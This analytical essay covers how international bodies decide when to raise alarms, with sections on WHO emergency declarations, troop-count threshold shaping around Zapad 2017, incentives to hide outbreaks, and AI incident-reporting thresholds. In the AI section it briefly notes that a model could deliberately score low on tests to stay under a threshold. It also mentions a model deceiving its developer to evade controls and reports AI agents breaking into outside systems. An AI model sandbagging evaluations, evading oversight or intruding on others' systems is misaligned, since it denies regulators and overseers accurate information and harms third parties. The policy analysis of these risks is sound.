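Alliances explain recent sessions less well. Norway's *Special Sessions of the Human Rights Council* lists sessions from late 2021 to early 2025 on Sudan, Ethiopia, Ukraine, Iran, Sudan again and eastern Congo. Two more followed, on Sudan and Iran. Five of these eight sessions concerned African countries, but Congo asked for its own, and members ordered, without a vote, an urgent inquiry into atrocities in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, according to TRT World's *UN rights body orders urgent inquiry into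 violations in Sudan's Al Fasher*. The number of African cases is therefore weaker support for the old complaint about poorer states than it might seem.

Some governments object to country inquiries in general. Swissinfo reported that certain authoritarian states have historically regarded the Council's fact-finding bodies as a breach of sovereignty and now also cite the budget. It named China, Russia, Cuba and Egypt among the main critics. A government that opposed every country inquiry would pass the consistency test, but all four voted for the Gaza mission in 2009.

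### Three criteria for a health emergency

WHO's member states relied on expert advice and written criteria to keep alliances from influencing which health events are declared emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is extraordinary, endangers public health in other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. For each event, WHO assembles a new Emergency Committee from a roster of experts to advise the Director-General.

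The committees publish a statement after each meeting. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), Mullen, Potter and colleagues read 66 of these statements on nine outbreaks, from influenza in 2009 to the start of COVID-19. They recorded which of the three criteria the committee cited in each statement and how it explained its advice. They found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met, and interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently.

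A later study in *BMC Public Health*, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), extends the record to 101 statements from ten committees, up to November 2023. Seven of the ten events had led to a declaration. One researcher coded the statements by hand, without preset categories, and the team then agreed on the main themes. This is reasonable for exploring a new body of documents, but another reader might have sorted the statements differently.

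The study confirms the earlier finding and adds some pairs of events suited to the consistency test. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease that emerged in the Middle East, advised against a declaration partly because nobody had established human-to-human transmission. The COVID-19 committee found at its first meeting that people were infecting one another, but no declaration followed. In 2016, the Zika committee treated large gaps in knowledge as a reason to declare an emergency, although such gaps are not among the criteria.

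Committees have also explained their reasoning more since the pandemic. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria at length.

Neither study shows that alliances caused the inconsistency. WHO picks a new committee for each event, so some variation would occur even if every member ignored politics. Committees may also have had good reasons that they left out of a short statement, as the 2025 study acknowledges. Showing favouritism would require comparing how WHO treated similar outbreaks in powerful and weak states, and ten events are too few for a reliable comparison.

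### Four meetings on Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 is a better test than most comparisons between two outbreaks, because one committee judged the same event four times.

At its first meeting, in October 2018, the committee advised against declaring a PHEIC. It gave the same advice in April 2019, while warning of a "very high risk of regional spread". The virus had not yet crossed a border, but the second criterion is a risk to other states, so a committee does not have to wait for the virus to reach one.

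By the third meeting, on 14 June, Uganda had cases. The committee accepted that the disease had spread internationally and called the outbreak "an extraordinary event", so the first two criteria were met. It still advised against a declaration because it judged that formal recommendations from WHO would not improve the response. Its chair said there was "really nothing to be gained" and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might close their borders and harm Congo's economy (quoted in O'Neill Institute, 2020).

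The committee met for the fourth time a month later, in July, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of two million that the committee called the gateway to the rest of Congo and the world. This time it found that the outbreak met the conditions for a PHEIC. Members also thought that the epidemic had received too little attention and that a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts".

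The main criticism is that in June the committee considered whether a declaration would do any good, when it was supposed to decide whether the outbreak met three criteria. The O'Neill Institute's essay argues that the outbreak had already met the legal definition when WHO declined to declare an emergency. The committee's reasoning in July had a similar flaw. It cited a lack of global attention as a reason to declare, although attention is not a criterion either, and only weeks earlier it had cited the risk of border closures as a reason not to.

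In the committee's defence, one can argue that an event does not meet the third criterion if the response is already well coordinated, though "potentially requires" is a low bar. The Director-General must also consider the risk of interference with international traffic under the Regulations, so there is some basis in the text for weighing the risk of border closures. The members may simply have thought it absurd to sound an alarm that they expected to hurt the people it was meant to help.

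The evidence from these meetings suggests that the committee went beyond its criteria because it worried about a poor country's economy. Nothing in it suggests that the committee favoured an ally or punished a rival. This is a much milder form of politicization than the bloc voting over Sri Lanka, but it still left governments unable to predict what would count as an emergency.

### COVID-19 and mpox

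The suspicion of favouring a powerful state is stronger for the first COVID-19 meeting. Jee (2020), one of the emergency committee's 15 members, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 without a declaration, then again on 30 January, when WHO declared a PHEIC on its advice. By the time of the first refusal, China had put 48 million people under quarantine.

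At the press conference the chair, Didier Houssin, said that the committee had no competence to address political aspects, but also that members had considered how people in China would perceive a declaration. This could reflect deference to Beijing or ordinary concern for people in the middle of an epidemic. The committee changed its mind a week later, citing a significant number of new cases in other countries, which fits the second criterion well. The meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese pressure contributed to the delay.

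In early 2020, the O'Neill Institute's essay called it "hard to imagine" a Director-General breaking with the committee, because doing so would look entirely political. Eccleston-Turner and Wenham (2022) likewise argue, in the conclusion of their book on PHEIC declarations, that the committee had become the real decision-maker. They say it had used this position to consider social, economic and political factors that the criteria leave out.

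At its first meeting on mpox, in June 2022, the committee noted that few patients were severely ill but that the virus was spreading in countries with no earlier outbreaks. Members disagreed, and the committee advised against a declaration. After it met again in July, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC without its agreement, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration. He judged that the event met all three criteria.

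Tedros's decision had the advantage that everyone knew who had made it. The committee's published statements also set out the disagreement among experts who had looked at the same facts. Some members said that the criteria were inadequate for the decision. If so, selecting better or more independent experts would not have produced a single right answer.

### What expert committees hide

Expert committees probably remove some politics. Their members do not vote on behalf of a bloc of allied governments, and nothing in the Ebola or mpox decisions resembles the roll call on Sri Lanka. But the committees also make the remaining politics harder to see. Uruguay's 2009 vote is public, while WHO gives little public information about how its committees vote or resolve disagreements and never has to disclose what members said.

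The O'Neill Institute's essay argues that this arrangement gives the Director-General "cover" for unpopular decisions, because it is hard to object to the advice of the world's best experts. The affected government can also influence the committee, since at least one member should be an expert nominated by a state where the event arises. The essay concedes that secrecy might encourage governments to share information and members to speak freely. It proposes adding political, economic and legal experts to the committee and admitting that the decision is partly theirs. That would be more honest, but it would also give every government a better argument for adding its own expert.

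A more modest remedy is to publish reasons. If a committee has to explain which criteria an event met, and why, later readers can check its decision against those criteria. But the committee may also get better at deciding on other grounds and then writing reasons that fit the criteria, so a longer statement does not prove a better decision. Naming the members lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, which COVID-19 committees began to address in their statements, but it also shows governments whom to pressure.

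The 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations came into force in September 2025, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. They created the "pandemic emergency" level and a committee of member states to help carry out the Regulations, but they did not settle how to interpret the three original criteria. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* warns that the new level may make matters worse, because its test of wide geographical spread overlaps with the existing criterion on international spread. Those who decide whether an event qualifies must now interpret both phrases.

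WHO used the amended rules in May 2026, when a rare species of Ebola virus called Bundibugyo was spreading in eastern Congo. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, before any committee had met. Three days later, he said that no Director-General had done this before, that he had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and that he had judged the need urgent (WHO, 2026).

His declaration in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addressed each criterion in turn. As evidence that the event was "extraordinary", he listed eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Congo's Ituri province, at least four deaths among health workers, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a sign that the outbreak was much larger than the case count. As evidence of international spread, he cited two confirmed cases in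 Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link to each other. He found the third criterion met because the affected countries needed international help to learn the extent of the outbreak and control it.

The outbreak is similar enough to the one in June 2019 to repeat the consistency test. Both affected Ituri and North Kivu and had reached Uganda, and fighting and population movement made both difficult to control. WHO declined to declare the first an emergency at that stage but declared the second one within days. Tedros noted a relevant difference in his statement, which was that Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine or treatment, unlike the Ebola species in the earlier epidemic. But he gave this as a reason for calling the event extraordinary, and the committee had already called the earlier outbreak extraordinary in June 2019. The different result therefore seems to come more from a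 change in how WHO uses the alarm than from the criteria. This change is inconsistent with the earlier decision, but it may well be an improvement after the criticism of WHO's slowness over Ebola and COVID-19.

The speed also depended on cooperative governments. Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness about the risk to other countries. He has not yet declared a PHEIC in this way over the objections of a powerful state, which would put much more pressure on a fast decision by one official.

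The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. Three days later WHO published *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which has several pages of recommendations and two sentences on the committee's views. Neither sentence mentions a disagreement or a vote.

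## Keeping an event below the reporting threshold

WHO could declare the Bundibugyo emergency within days because Congo and Uganda told it what they knew. A government or company that doesn't want a meeting can often prevent one before any gatekeeper is involved, by keeping the event below the reporting threshold.

### Four methods and two innocent explanations

The chemical plant in the river treaty example kept each day's release just under the reportable amount. This is splitting, which means dividing one activity into parts that each stay under the limit. The plant's managers could instead choose the measurement, for example by taking water samples after heavy rain, when the river dilutes the solvent. They could read a definition narrowly and decide that solvent seeping from a cracked tank is not a "release". Or they could delay by using a laboratory that takes weeks to produce a reportable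 result.

Managers who are honestly unsure may produce the same low or late figure as managers who want to avoid a report, but they take more samples, pass on a range instead of the lowest number, and warn that it may change. Managers who want to avoid a report tend to stop measuring once they have a convenient result. Choosing the method after seeing the results also counts against them, as does using a different method when a high number suits them, such as in an insurance claim. Delay probably leaves the clearest evidence. If a plant gave its own workers bottled water on Monday but didn't tell the ministry until Friday, its managers were sure enough to report the event on Monday.

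Sometimes the threshold is out of date. The Health Regulations once required governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. SARS, a new and deadly pneumonia that appeared in China in late 2002, was not on the list. China did great harm by not reporting it that winter, but did not breach the duty to notify those three diseases.

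If there are many reports to compare, their distribution can help show whether events fall below the threshold because it is old or because they were shaped to stay under it. Events that fall below it by accident should be spread across all lower levels, while shaped events will cluster just beneath it. Most international agreements produce too few reports for this test.

### When concealment pays

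A state or company that cares only about its own losses will report an event if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × added penalty.

Reporting an event can lead to closed borders, lost customers or an embarrassing meeting. The added penalty for concealment is how much worse off the concealer is if found out than if the event stays hidden. This includes the closed borders it had hoped to avoid and any punishment for hiding the event.

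| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Added penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | Conceal |
| Discovery is twice as likely | 100 | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | Report |
| Compensation covers half the cost | 50 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | Report |
| Discovery is likely, but the concealer has an excuse | 100 | 0.6 | 120 | 72 | Conceal |

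The last row helps explain why threshold shaping is more attractive than an outright lie. A government that has declared 12,700 troops under a limit of 13,000, or has a lawyer's opinion that its leak was not a "release", can say it followed the rules. That excuse reduces the penalty even if everyone finds out what it did.

The numbers are invented, and real governments can only guess at the chance of discovery. The calculation also treats a state as a single decision-maker. A provincial health official may lose their job for reporting an outbreak, while the penalty for hiding it falls on the whole country a year later. Hiding the outbreak can then benefit the official even when it is a terrible choice for the state.

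### The Vienna Document and Zapad 2017

Threshold shaping is unusually easy to measure in military exercises because the main threshold is a number of troops. The Vienna Document is a set of transparency rules for members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly all European countries. States must notify one another before activities of at least 9,000 troops and allow observation if at least 13,000 take part, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). Reaching 13,000 troops triggers observation rather than a meeting, but states have the same incentive to stay below the threshold.

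These thresholds have fallen over time. The OSCE traces them to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required advance notice only of exercises with 25,000 or more military personnel. Notice is normally due 42 days ahead.

Armies also hold unannounced exercises to check that their units are ready to fight. Because the troops get no warning, the Vienna Document exempts these exercises from the 42 days' notice and requires notification only when they begin. The state must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours, so it could test a very large force for three days with no foreign observers present.

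In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which observers must be invited. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* reports that Belarus gave this figure in its formal notice to the OSCE. NATO (2017) reported that Russia declined to give notice of the exercise. Only 2,500 of the declared troops were to exercise on Russian territory, well below the notification level.

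In *Zapad-2017* (2017), published by the London defence institute RUSI, the analyst Igor Sutyagin checked the number of troops Russia had declared before the exercise began. He worked out which units owned the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery that Russia had declared. The units on Russian soil had about 4,700 men, not the declared 2,500, which raised the total to at least 14,900. He then added large formations that Russia had not declared as part of the exercise. He also noted that Russia's defence ministry had asked for 4,162 railway carriages to move equipment to Belarus, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016.

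| Who gave the figure | Troops in Zapad 2017 |
|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 |
| Sutyagin, units openly taking part | At least 14,900 |
| Ben Hodges, commander of US ground forces in Europe | More than 40,000 |
| Sutyagin, with undeclared formations | 65,000–70,000 |
| NATO, after the exercise | Nearly 100,000 |
| Polish general staff | About 100,000 |
| Lithuania | 140,000 |
| Ukraine | 240,000 |

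Nordwall's *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (2017) reports that NATO's figure covered troops from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, disputed the figure and objected to what the alliance was counting. Hodges said Russia had split the drills into smaller events to evade the reporting rules, according to SpaceWar's *NATO challenges Russia on military drill numbers*.

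The dispute is mainly about whether a state has split up an exercise and what counts as a single exercise. The Vienna Document counts forces together if they take part in one exercise under a single operational command. If an airborne division trains in northern Russia during the same week as Zapad, someone has to decide whether it belongs to the exercise. The second part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) calls it a standard Russian trick to deny that separate exercises follow a unified plan. On the other side, Grushko argues that a large army always has some troops training somewhere.

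Sutyagin's lower figure matters more than the six-figure estimates because it does not depend on any view of the wider plan. However, he seems to have counted the units at full strength. If those on Russian soil had turned up at less than about 60 per cent of full strength, the total would have stayed below 13,000. That is possible, but the railway carriages make it hard to believe that the whole exercise was as small as declared. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* concluded, probably rightly, that the claim to have stayed below 13,000 was certainly false and that a forecast of 100,000 by Germany's defence minister was massively exaggerated.

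Russia's record makes an honest mistake less likely. NATO officials told the German broadcaster DW that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. Before a 2008 exercise, Russian authorities announced 8,000 troops, below even the notification threshold. Official Russian sources later put the figure at 15,000, according to RUSI.

Hiding the numbers also encouraged the other side to exaggerate. *Postscript to Zapad-2017* (2017), published by ZOiS, a Berlin research centre on eastern Europe, found that the exercise was largely defensive and less alarming than expected. Observers could have established much of this at the time, so by avoiding them Russia may have made its neighbours more afraid than they needed to be.

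The 2012 parliamentary proposal to lower the thresholds would open more exercises to scrutiny, but a state that declares 12,700 troops when the limit is 13,000 can declare 8,700 when it is 9,000. States can also voluntarily disclose more than the rules require. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, proposed that Russia be more open about its unannounced readiness checks without waiting for a new Vienna Document. Belarus notified the other states of a snap exercise in February 2025, and its state news agency stressed that the notice was voluntary (BelTA, *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness*, 2025). Voluntary notice is useful when relations are calm, but a government can stop giving it when others most need it.

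### Why governments hide outbreaks

In 1991 Peru reported an outbreak of cholera, and its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). Health ministers who remember the case have a reason to delay reporting an outbreak while they wait for another test.

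*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendations during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that a WHO declaration can provoke such barriers. If so, each declaration makes the next government with an outbreak less willing to give WHO the information it needs to declare an emergency.

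Weak laboratories and poor communications can also delay reports, so a delay doesn't prove concealment. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, examined how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness contributed to delays as well as inability. Both problems also exist inside countries, and a health ministry can report late because a district office kept the news from it. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) drew on the experience of field epidemiologists and found shortages of staff and diagnostic tests, and political and bureaucratic obstacles.

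#### A model of the decision

Malani and Laxminarayan's model has three players: a country where an outbreak may occur, its trading partners, and WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for disease and, if it finds an outbreak, whether to report it. WHO can then send medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely, while the trading partners can close their borders. WHO and the partners can't coordinate, so the country may face border closures without enough help to make up for them.

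In the basic version, the country reports if

loss from border closures ≤ (chance of an epidemic without help − chance with help) × harm from an epidemic.

Suppose an epidemic would cost the country 1,000, and WHO's help would reduce the epidemic's probability from 0.5 to 0.3. The help is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the country reports only if border closures cost it 200 or less. In this version, nobody punishes the country for having hidden the outbreak, so medical help is its only incentive to report. One reason the paper gives for the lack of punishment is that governments would find it politically unpalatable to punish a country in the middle of an epidemic.

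The model also suggests that paying for better surveillance won't by itself lead countries to report. Once a country has a positive test, it has already spent the money on testing, so whether it reports depends on the border closures and the help that would follow.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, also find that suspicion can encourage reporting. In the starting case of the simple calculation, suppose that nervous partners have already cut 70 of the 100 in trade that a report would cost. Reporting now costs only 30 more, and discovery costs 130 more instead of 200. The expected further loss from concealment is 0.3 × 130 = 39, which exceeds 30, so the government should report. They also find that better tests may discourage reporting, because partners react more harshly to a more reliable positive result and worry less when a country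 reports nothing.

These results depend on partners reacting sensibly to the quality of the evidence, which Peru's neighbours may not have done. The second result is a reason not to expect better monitoring to solve the problem, but it isn't an argument against better tests, which also help doctors contain the disease.

#### Meningitis in Africa

Meningitis reporting by African countries came close to a test of these incentives. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with the disease. Reporting meningitis could therefore cause trouble for a country's pilgrims. From 1996, reporting brought a reward, because a new international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that showed they had an epidemic.

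*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 countries before and after each change. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5 per cent of the countries stopped reporting any cases each year. Once vaccine supply depended on reports, about 6 per cent more countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar shifts.

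The countries that stopped reporting were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", where the disease is common. A country with only a few cases could claim to have none more plausibly than one with a long history of epidemics. This fits well with countries keeping events below the reporting threshold, since small events are the easiest to conceal.

The study cannot prove that incentives caused the changes, as its authors acknowledge. WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when the vaccine scheme began, and that alone would have raised the numbers. But a better method should have helped most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it. The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the deterrent, because the fall under the Saudi rule is smaller and less certain when measles is the comparison.

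#### Reports that don't come from governments

Health authorities in Guangdong, in southern China, told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. China did not tell WHO until February 2003 and did not let WHO's teams visit the province until April. Meanwhile, news of the outbreak spread through text and internet messages from ordinary people and through services such as ProMED-mail, which collects outbreak reports by email. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these reports led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak.

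The 2005 International Health Regulations explicitly allow WHO to use unofficial reports, which it then asks the government to verify. This makes an unreported event more likely to be discovered, so a government that expects WHO to ask about an event soon gains little by waiting to report it.

How much unofficial reports help still depends on the country. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* links internet access and press freedom to shorter delays. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that the lag between reports on ProMED-mail and those from WHO was associated with civil liberties and human development. These are correlations, and richer, freer countries also tend to have better laboratories, which could also shorten delays. But if the link is causal, unofficial reports help least where governments are most able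 to hide an outbreak.

### Thresholds for AI

Under AI laws, whether a developer must report incidents depends on how much computing it uses in training and, in some places, how much money it makes. The laws also list which incidents must be reported and set deadlines for reporting them.

| Law | Main threshold | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
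| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | That a model has reached the threshold; serious incidents | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents |

Training compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But a compute threshold can become outdated even if every developer acts in good faith. If engineers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing, models that the law was meant to cover will fall below the limit. A revenue threshold can also miss such models, since a well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything.

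The drafters of California's law anticipated some of the ways companies could split up training or revenue to stay below its thresholds. The law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and combines a company's revenue with that of its affiliates. Developers have more freedom in how they measure computing. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's design, or multiply the number of chips by their running time and average use. The two estimates will rarely agree exactly, and near the limit the choice between them could decide whether the law applies.

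The incident definitions also exclude a lot. In California, theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and loss of control over a model count if they cause death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition, depending on how one reads the clause on deception. A developer that decides not to report such a break-in may be reading the law either narrowly or correctly.

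An agreement could instead base its trigger on a model's capabilities, but capability scores depend heavily on the test method. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If a treaty required a meeting when a model reached 80 per cent, whether Astra triggered one would depend on which harness was used.

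The same problem affects the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider the figures robust. Both organisations published the alternatives, so neither was hiding anything. But a developer could choose the measurement that keeps it below a threshold by reporting only the lowest figure to a regulator. A model could also keep its own score below a threshold by deliberately doing badly on a test.

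The standard harness is better for comparing models because every developer uses the same one. For a safety trigger, though, the higher score may better show what customers or attackers could get out of the model. Drafters therefore need to specify which method counts before anyone has results, and should probably require the highest score from any method in normal use.

Delay is harder to judge from outside. By 25 September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, in incidents that the Associated Press dated to the summer. These dates suggest a gap of at least some days and perhaps months, but they aren't evidence of intentional delay because they don't show when OpenAI's staff discovered or understood the activity. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company that investigates slowly can report late without missing it, much as a health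 ministry can under the 24-hour rule.

### Remedies

#### Several indicators at once

A threshold that uses several indicators is harder to avoid than one that counts only troops or computing. If exceeding any one limit sets off the trigger, a state has to stay below all of them. The Vienna Document already counts tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery as well as troops. This did not bring observers to Zapad, but Sutyagin could use the equipment figures to check the number of troops.

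The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission treat a model that falls below the compute threshold as if it were above it, based on other signs such as test results and the number of users. This catches models that a fixed number would miss, but it gives the Commission discretion, which risks politicization. Each added indicator will also produce some false alarms. Requiring all the indicators to be met would reduce these, but then a state could avoid reporting an event by keeping just one indicator low.

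#### Adding up related activities

The direct way to counter splitting is to add up related activities, but it is hard to define which activities are related. A rule based on a common plan fits the abuse well, but outsiders rarely see the plan. A mechanical rule, which could add up all exercises within, say, 30 days and 500 kilometres of one another, would be easier to apply but would sometimes combine unrelated exercises. This seems acceptable for exercises, because the only consequence is a visit by observers. If the consequence were an emergency meeting with public accusations, the mechanical rule would cause more trouble, and rivals would have a reason to count as widely as NATO did.

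#### Reports from third parties

Outside reports affect a state's or company's decision to conceal an event more than a tighter definition does, because they don't depend on its cooperation. They may come from journalists, doctors, satellite companies or the victims of an incident. In July 2026, for example, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

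Accepting outside reports risks false ones, including deliberate ones by a rival. WHO limits the damage by letting anyone supply information but asking the government concerned to verify it before WHO acts. That request also warns the government and gives it some time to prepare its story. For AI, outside reports will work better for incidents that reach other people's computers than for those that stay inside a laboratory, where there may be no victim to notice them.

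#### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only other source of information about events inside a laboratory. California's law bars retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This should make discovery more likely, though in a small team a manager can often guess who reported. An employee may also see only part of the evidence and raise a sincere false alarm.

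Whistleblowers have the least protection in government projects. A treaty can prohibit states from punishing them, but a state that is hiding an event will call the report a leak of secrets. A treaty body could accept reports directly and conceal their source, but it would then have to ask other states to trust evidence whose origin they can't examine. This is a serious problem if the accused state says that a rival fabricated the evidence.

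#### Compensation

Compensation directly reduces what a country loses by reporting, and the meningitis study gives it stronger empirical support than most of the other remedies. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009) recommends more valuable medical help and perhaps money to offset the losses from border closures. It also warns that a country that can count on help in controlling outbreaks may do less to prevent them.

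Saak and Hennessy's *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* describes local agencies that have a reason to request help strategically because they know the higher authority can't grant every request. A fund that pays for reports could therefore lead to fewer missed alarms but more unnecessary ones. Paying AI companies to report their own accidents would be harder to defend than supplying vaccine to a poor country, though regulators could offer lower fines for prompt reports.

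#### A duty to consult near the threshold

An agreement could require a private consultation when an activity approaches the limit, for example at 80 per cent of it. For the Vienna Document's observer threshold, this would mean 10,400 troops, so the declared figure for Zapad would have required a consultation. A state could still avoid one by declaring 10,300 troops, but it would have less reason to, because a consultation is much less of a burden than a visit by foreign officers. In the starting case of the calculation, a consultation would reduce the burden from 100 to 40, which is below the expected penalty of 60.

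Existing agreements contain parts of this idea. The OSCE decided in 2012 that a state with no notifiable exercise in a calendar year should notify the others of one major exercise below the thresholds. This keeps states in the habit of notifying, but each state chooses which exercise to report. The Vienna Document also lets a state worried by unusual military activity ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. The Health Regulations provide for consultation when a government has too little information to assess an event, but do not require it.

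Other affected states may learn nothing from a private consultation, and a government could use it to look cooperative while it delays. Drafters could limit this by setting a date when the consultation ends and the government must either report the event or explain why it is below the threshold. They would also have to decide what the consulted body may tell other states, because a government that expects leaks will avoid consulting just as it avoids reporting.

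## When an alarm counts as false

If states and companies report more of what they know, more alarms will follow, and many will turn out to be about nothing. People call such alarms false, which can mean either that the feared event never happened or that nobody should have raised the alarm. Whether the caller was right to raise it depends on what they knew at the time, not on whether the event happened.

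In 2008 a media report suggested that bird flu was passing from person to person in Indonesia, which could have been the start of a pandemic. While checking the report, WHO took the first steps towards releasing its emergency stock of antiviral drugs. It soon found that the report was an unsubstantiated rumour and shipped nothing, according to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The alarm was false, but WHO was right to act on it, because the preparations required little and waiting might have done great harm if the report had been true.

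An alarm can also turn out to be true even though the person who raised it had no good evidence. In the river treaty example, suppose the downstream minister calls the council on a hunch, without any water samples, and the plant turns out to be leaking. If the council praises this minister and scolds one who acted on good but misleading samples, it will get more meetings called on hunches.

Alarms are harder to judge when the response may have prevented the harm. Suppose the council meets because solvent is seeping towards the river, and the plant's managers empty the tank. No fish die, and the owners say the ground would have held the solvent anyway. Counting this as a false alarm could punish the caller for successful prevention, but if the council accepts every claim of prevention, it can never find an alarm false. It can at least check whether the response came early enough to make a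 difference, and what happened in similar places where nobody acted.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Real emergencies are rare, so false alarms will be common even if the gatekeeper screens reports well. Suppose a treaty body receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 concern real emergencies. Its staff pass on 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly pass on 5 per cent of the rest. This produces 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5 per cent of 990). If each alarm leads to a meeting, about 85 per cent of the meetings will be held without a real emergency.

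The body could adopt a stricter screen that catches 70 per cent of real emergencies and passes only 1 per cent of non-emergencies.

| | Looser screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies caught | 9 | 7 |
| Real emergencies missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 41% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs as much as 50 needless meetings | About 100 meetings | About 160 meetings |

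The stricter screen prevents about 40 needless meetings but misses two more emergencies, so it is the better choice only if missing an emergency does less harm than holding about 20 needless meetings. It looks much better to anyone who counts only the meetings that took place. Delegates will remember the needless ones, but they may never hear about the reports that staff set aside.

### When to convene

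Someone who has to decide on a single report can compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *C* the cost of a needless meeting, and *M* the cost of a miss. Convening wastes (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, while not convening loses *p* × *M*. It is therefore better to convene when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*).

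If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless meeting, a meeting is justified when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. A caller who follows this rule and convenes over ten separate reports, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, should expect nine false alarms and will have been right to convene every time.

The rule also implies that the stricter screen rejects too many reports. If every report that passes it would also pass the looser one, then about 42 reports pass only the looser screen, and 2 of those are real emergencies. That is nearly 5 per cent, well above the 2 per cent bar, so the body should have met to discuss all of these reports.

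A miss does only as much harm as a prompt meeting would have prevented, so there is little reason to convene over a terrible earthquake that delegates can do nothing about. A needless meeting takes up delegates' time and may also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. Researchers have tried to measure this effect in experiments on repeated warnings.

### Where the rule strains

The rule needs a probability, and for a new kind of event there may be no good way to estimate one. Some people inferred from the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 that severity was declining, but WHO's review committee warned that four cases are too few to support that conclusion. Callers can still ask whether the probability is clearly above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 2 per cent, they don't need to know whether the true probability is 10 or 30 per cent.

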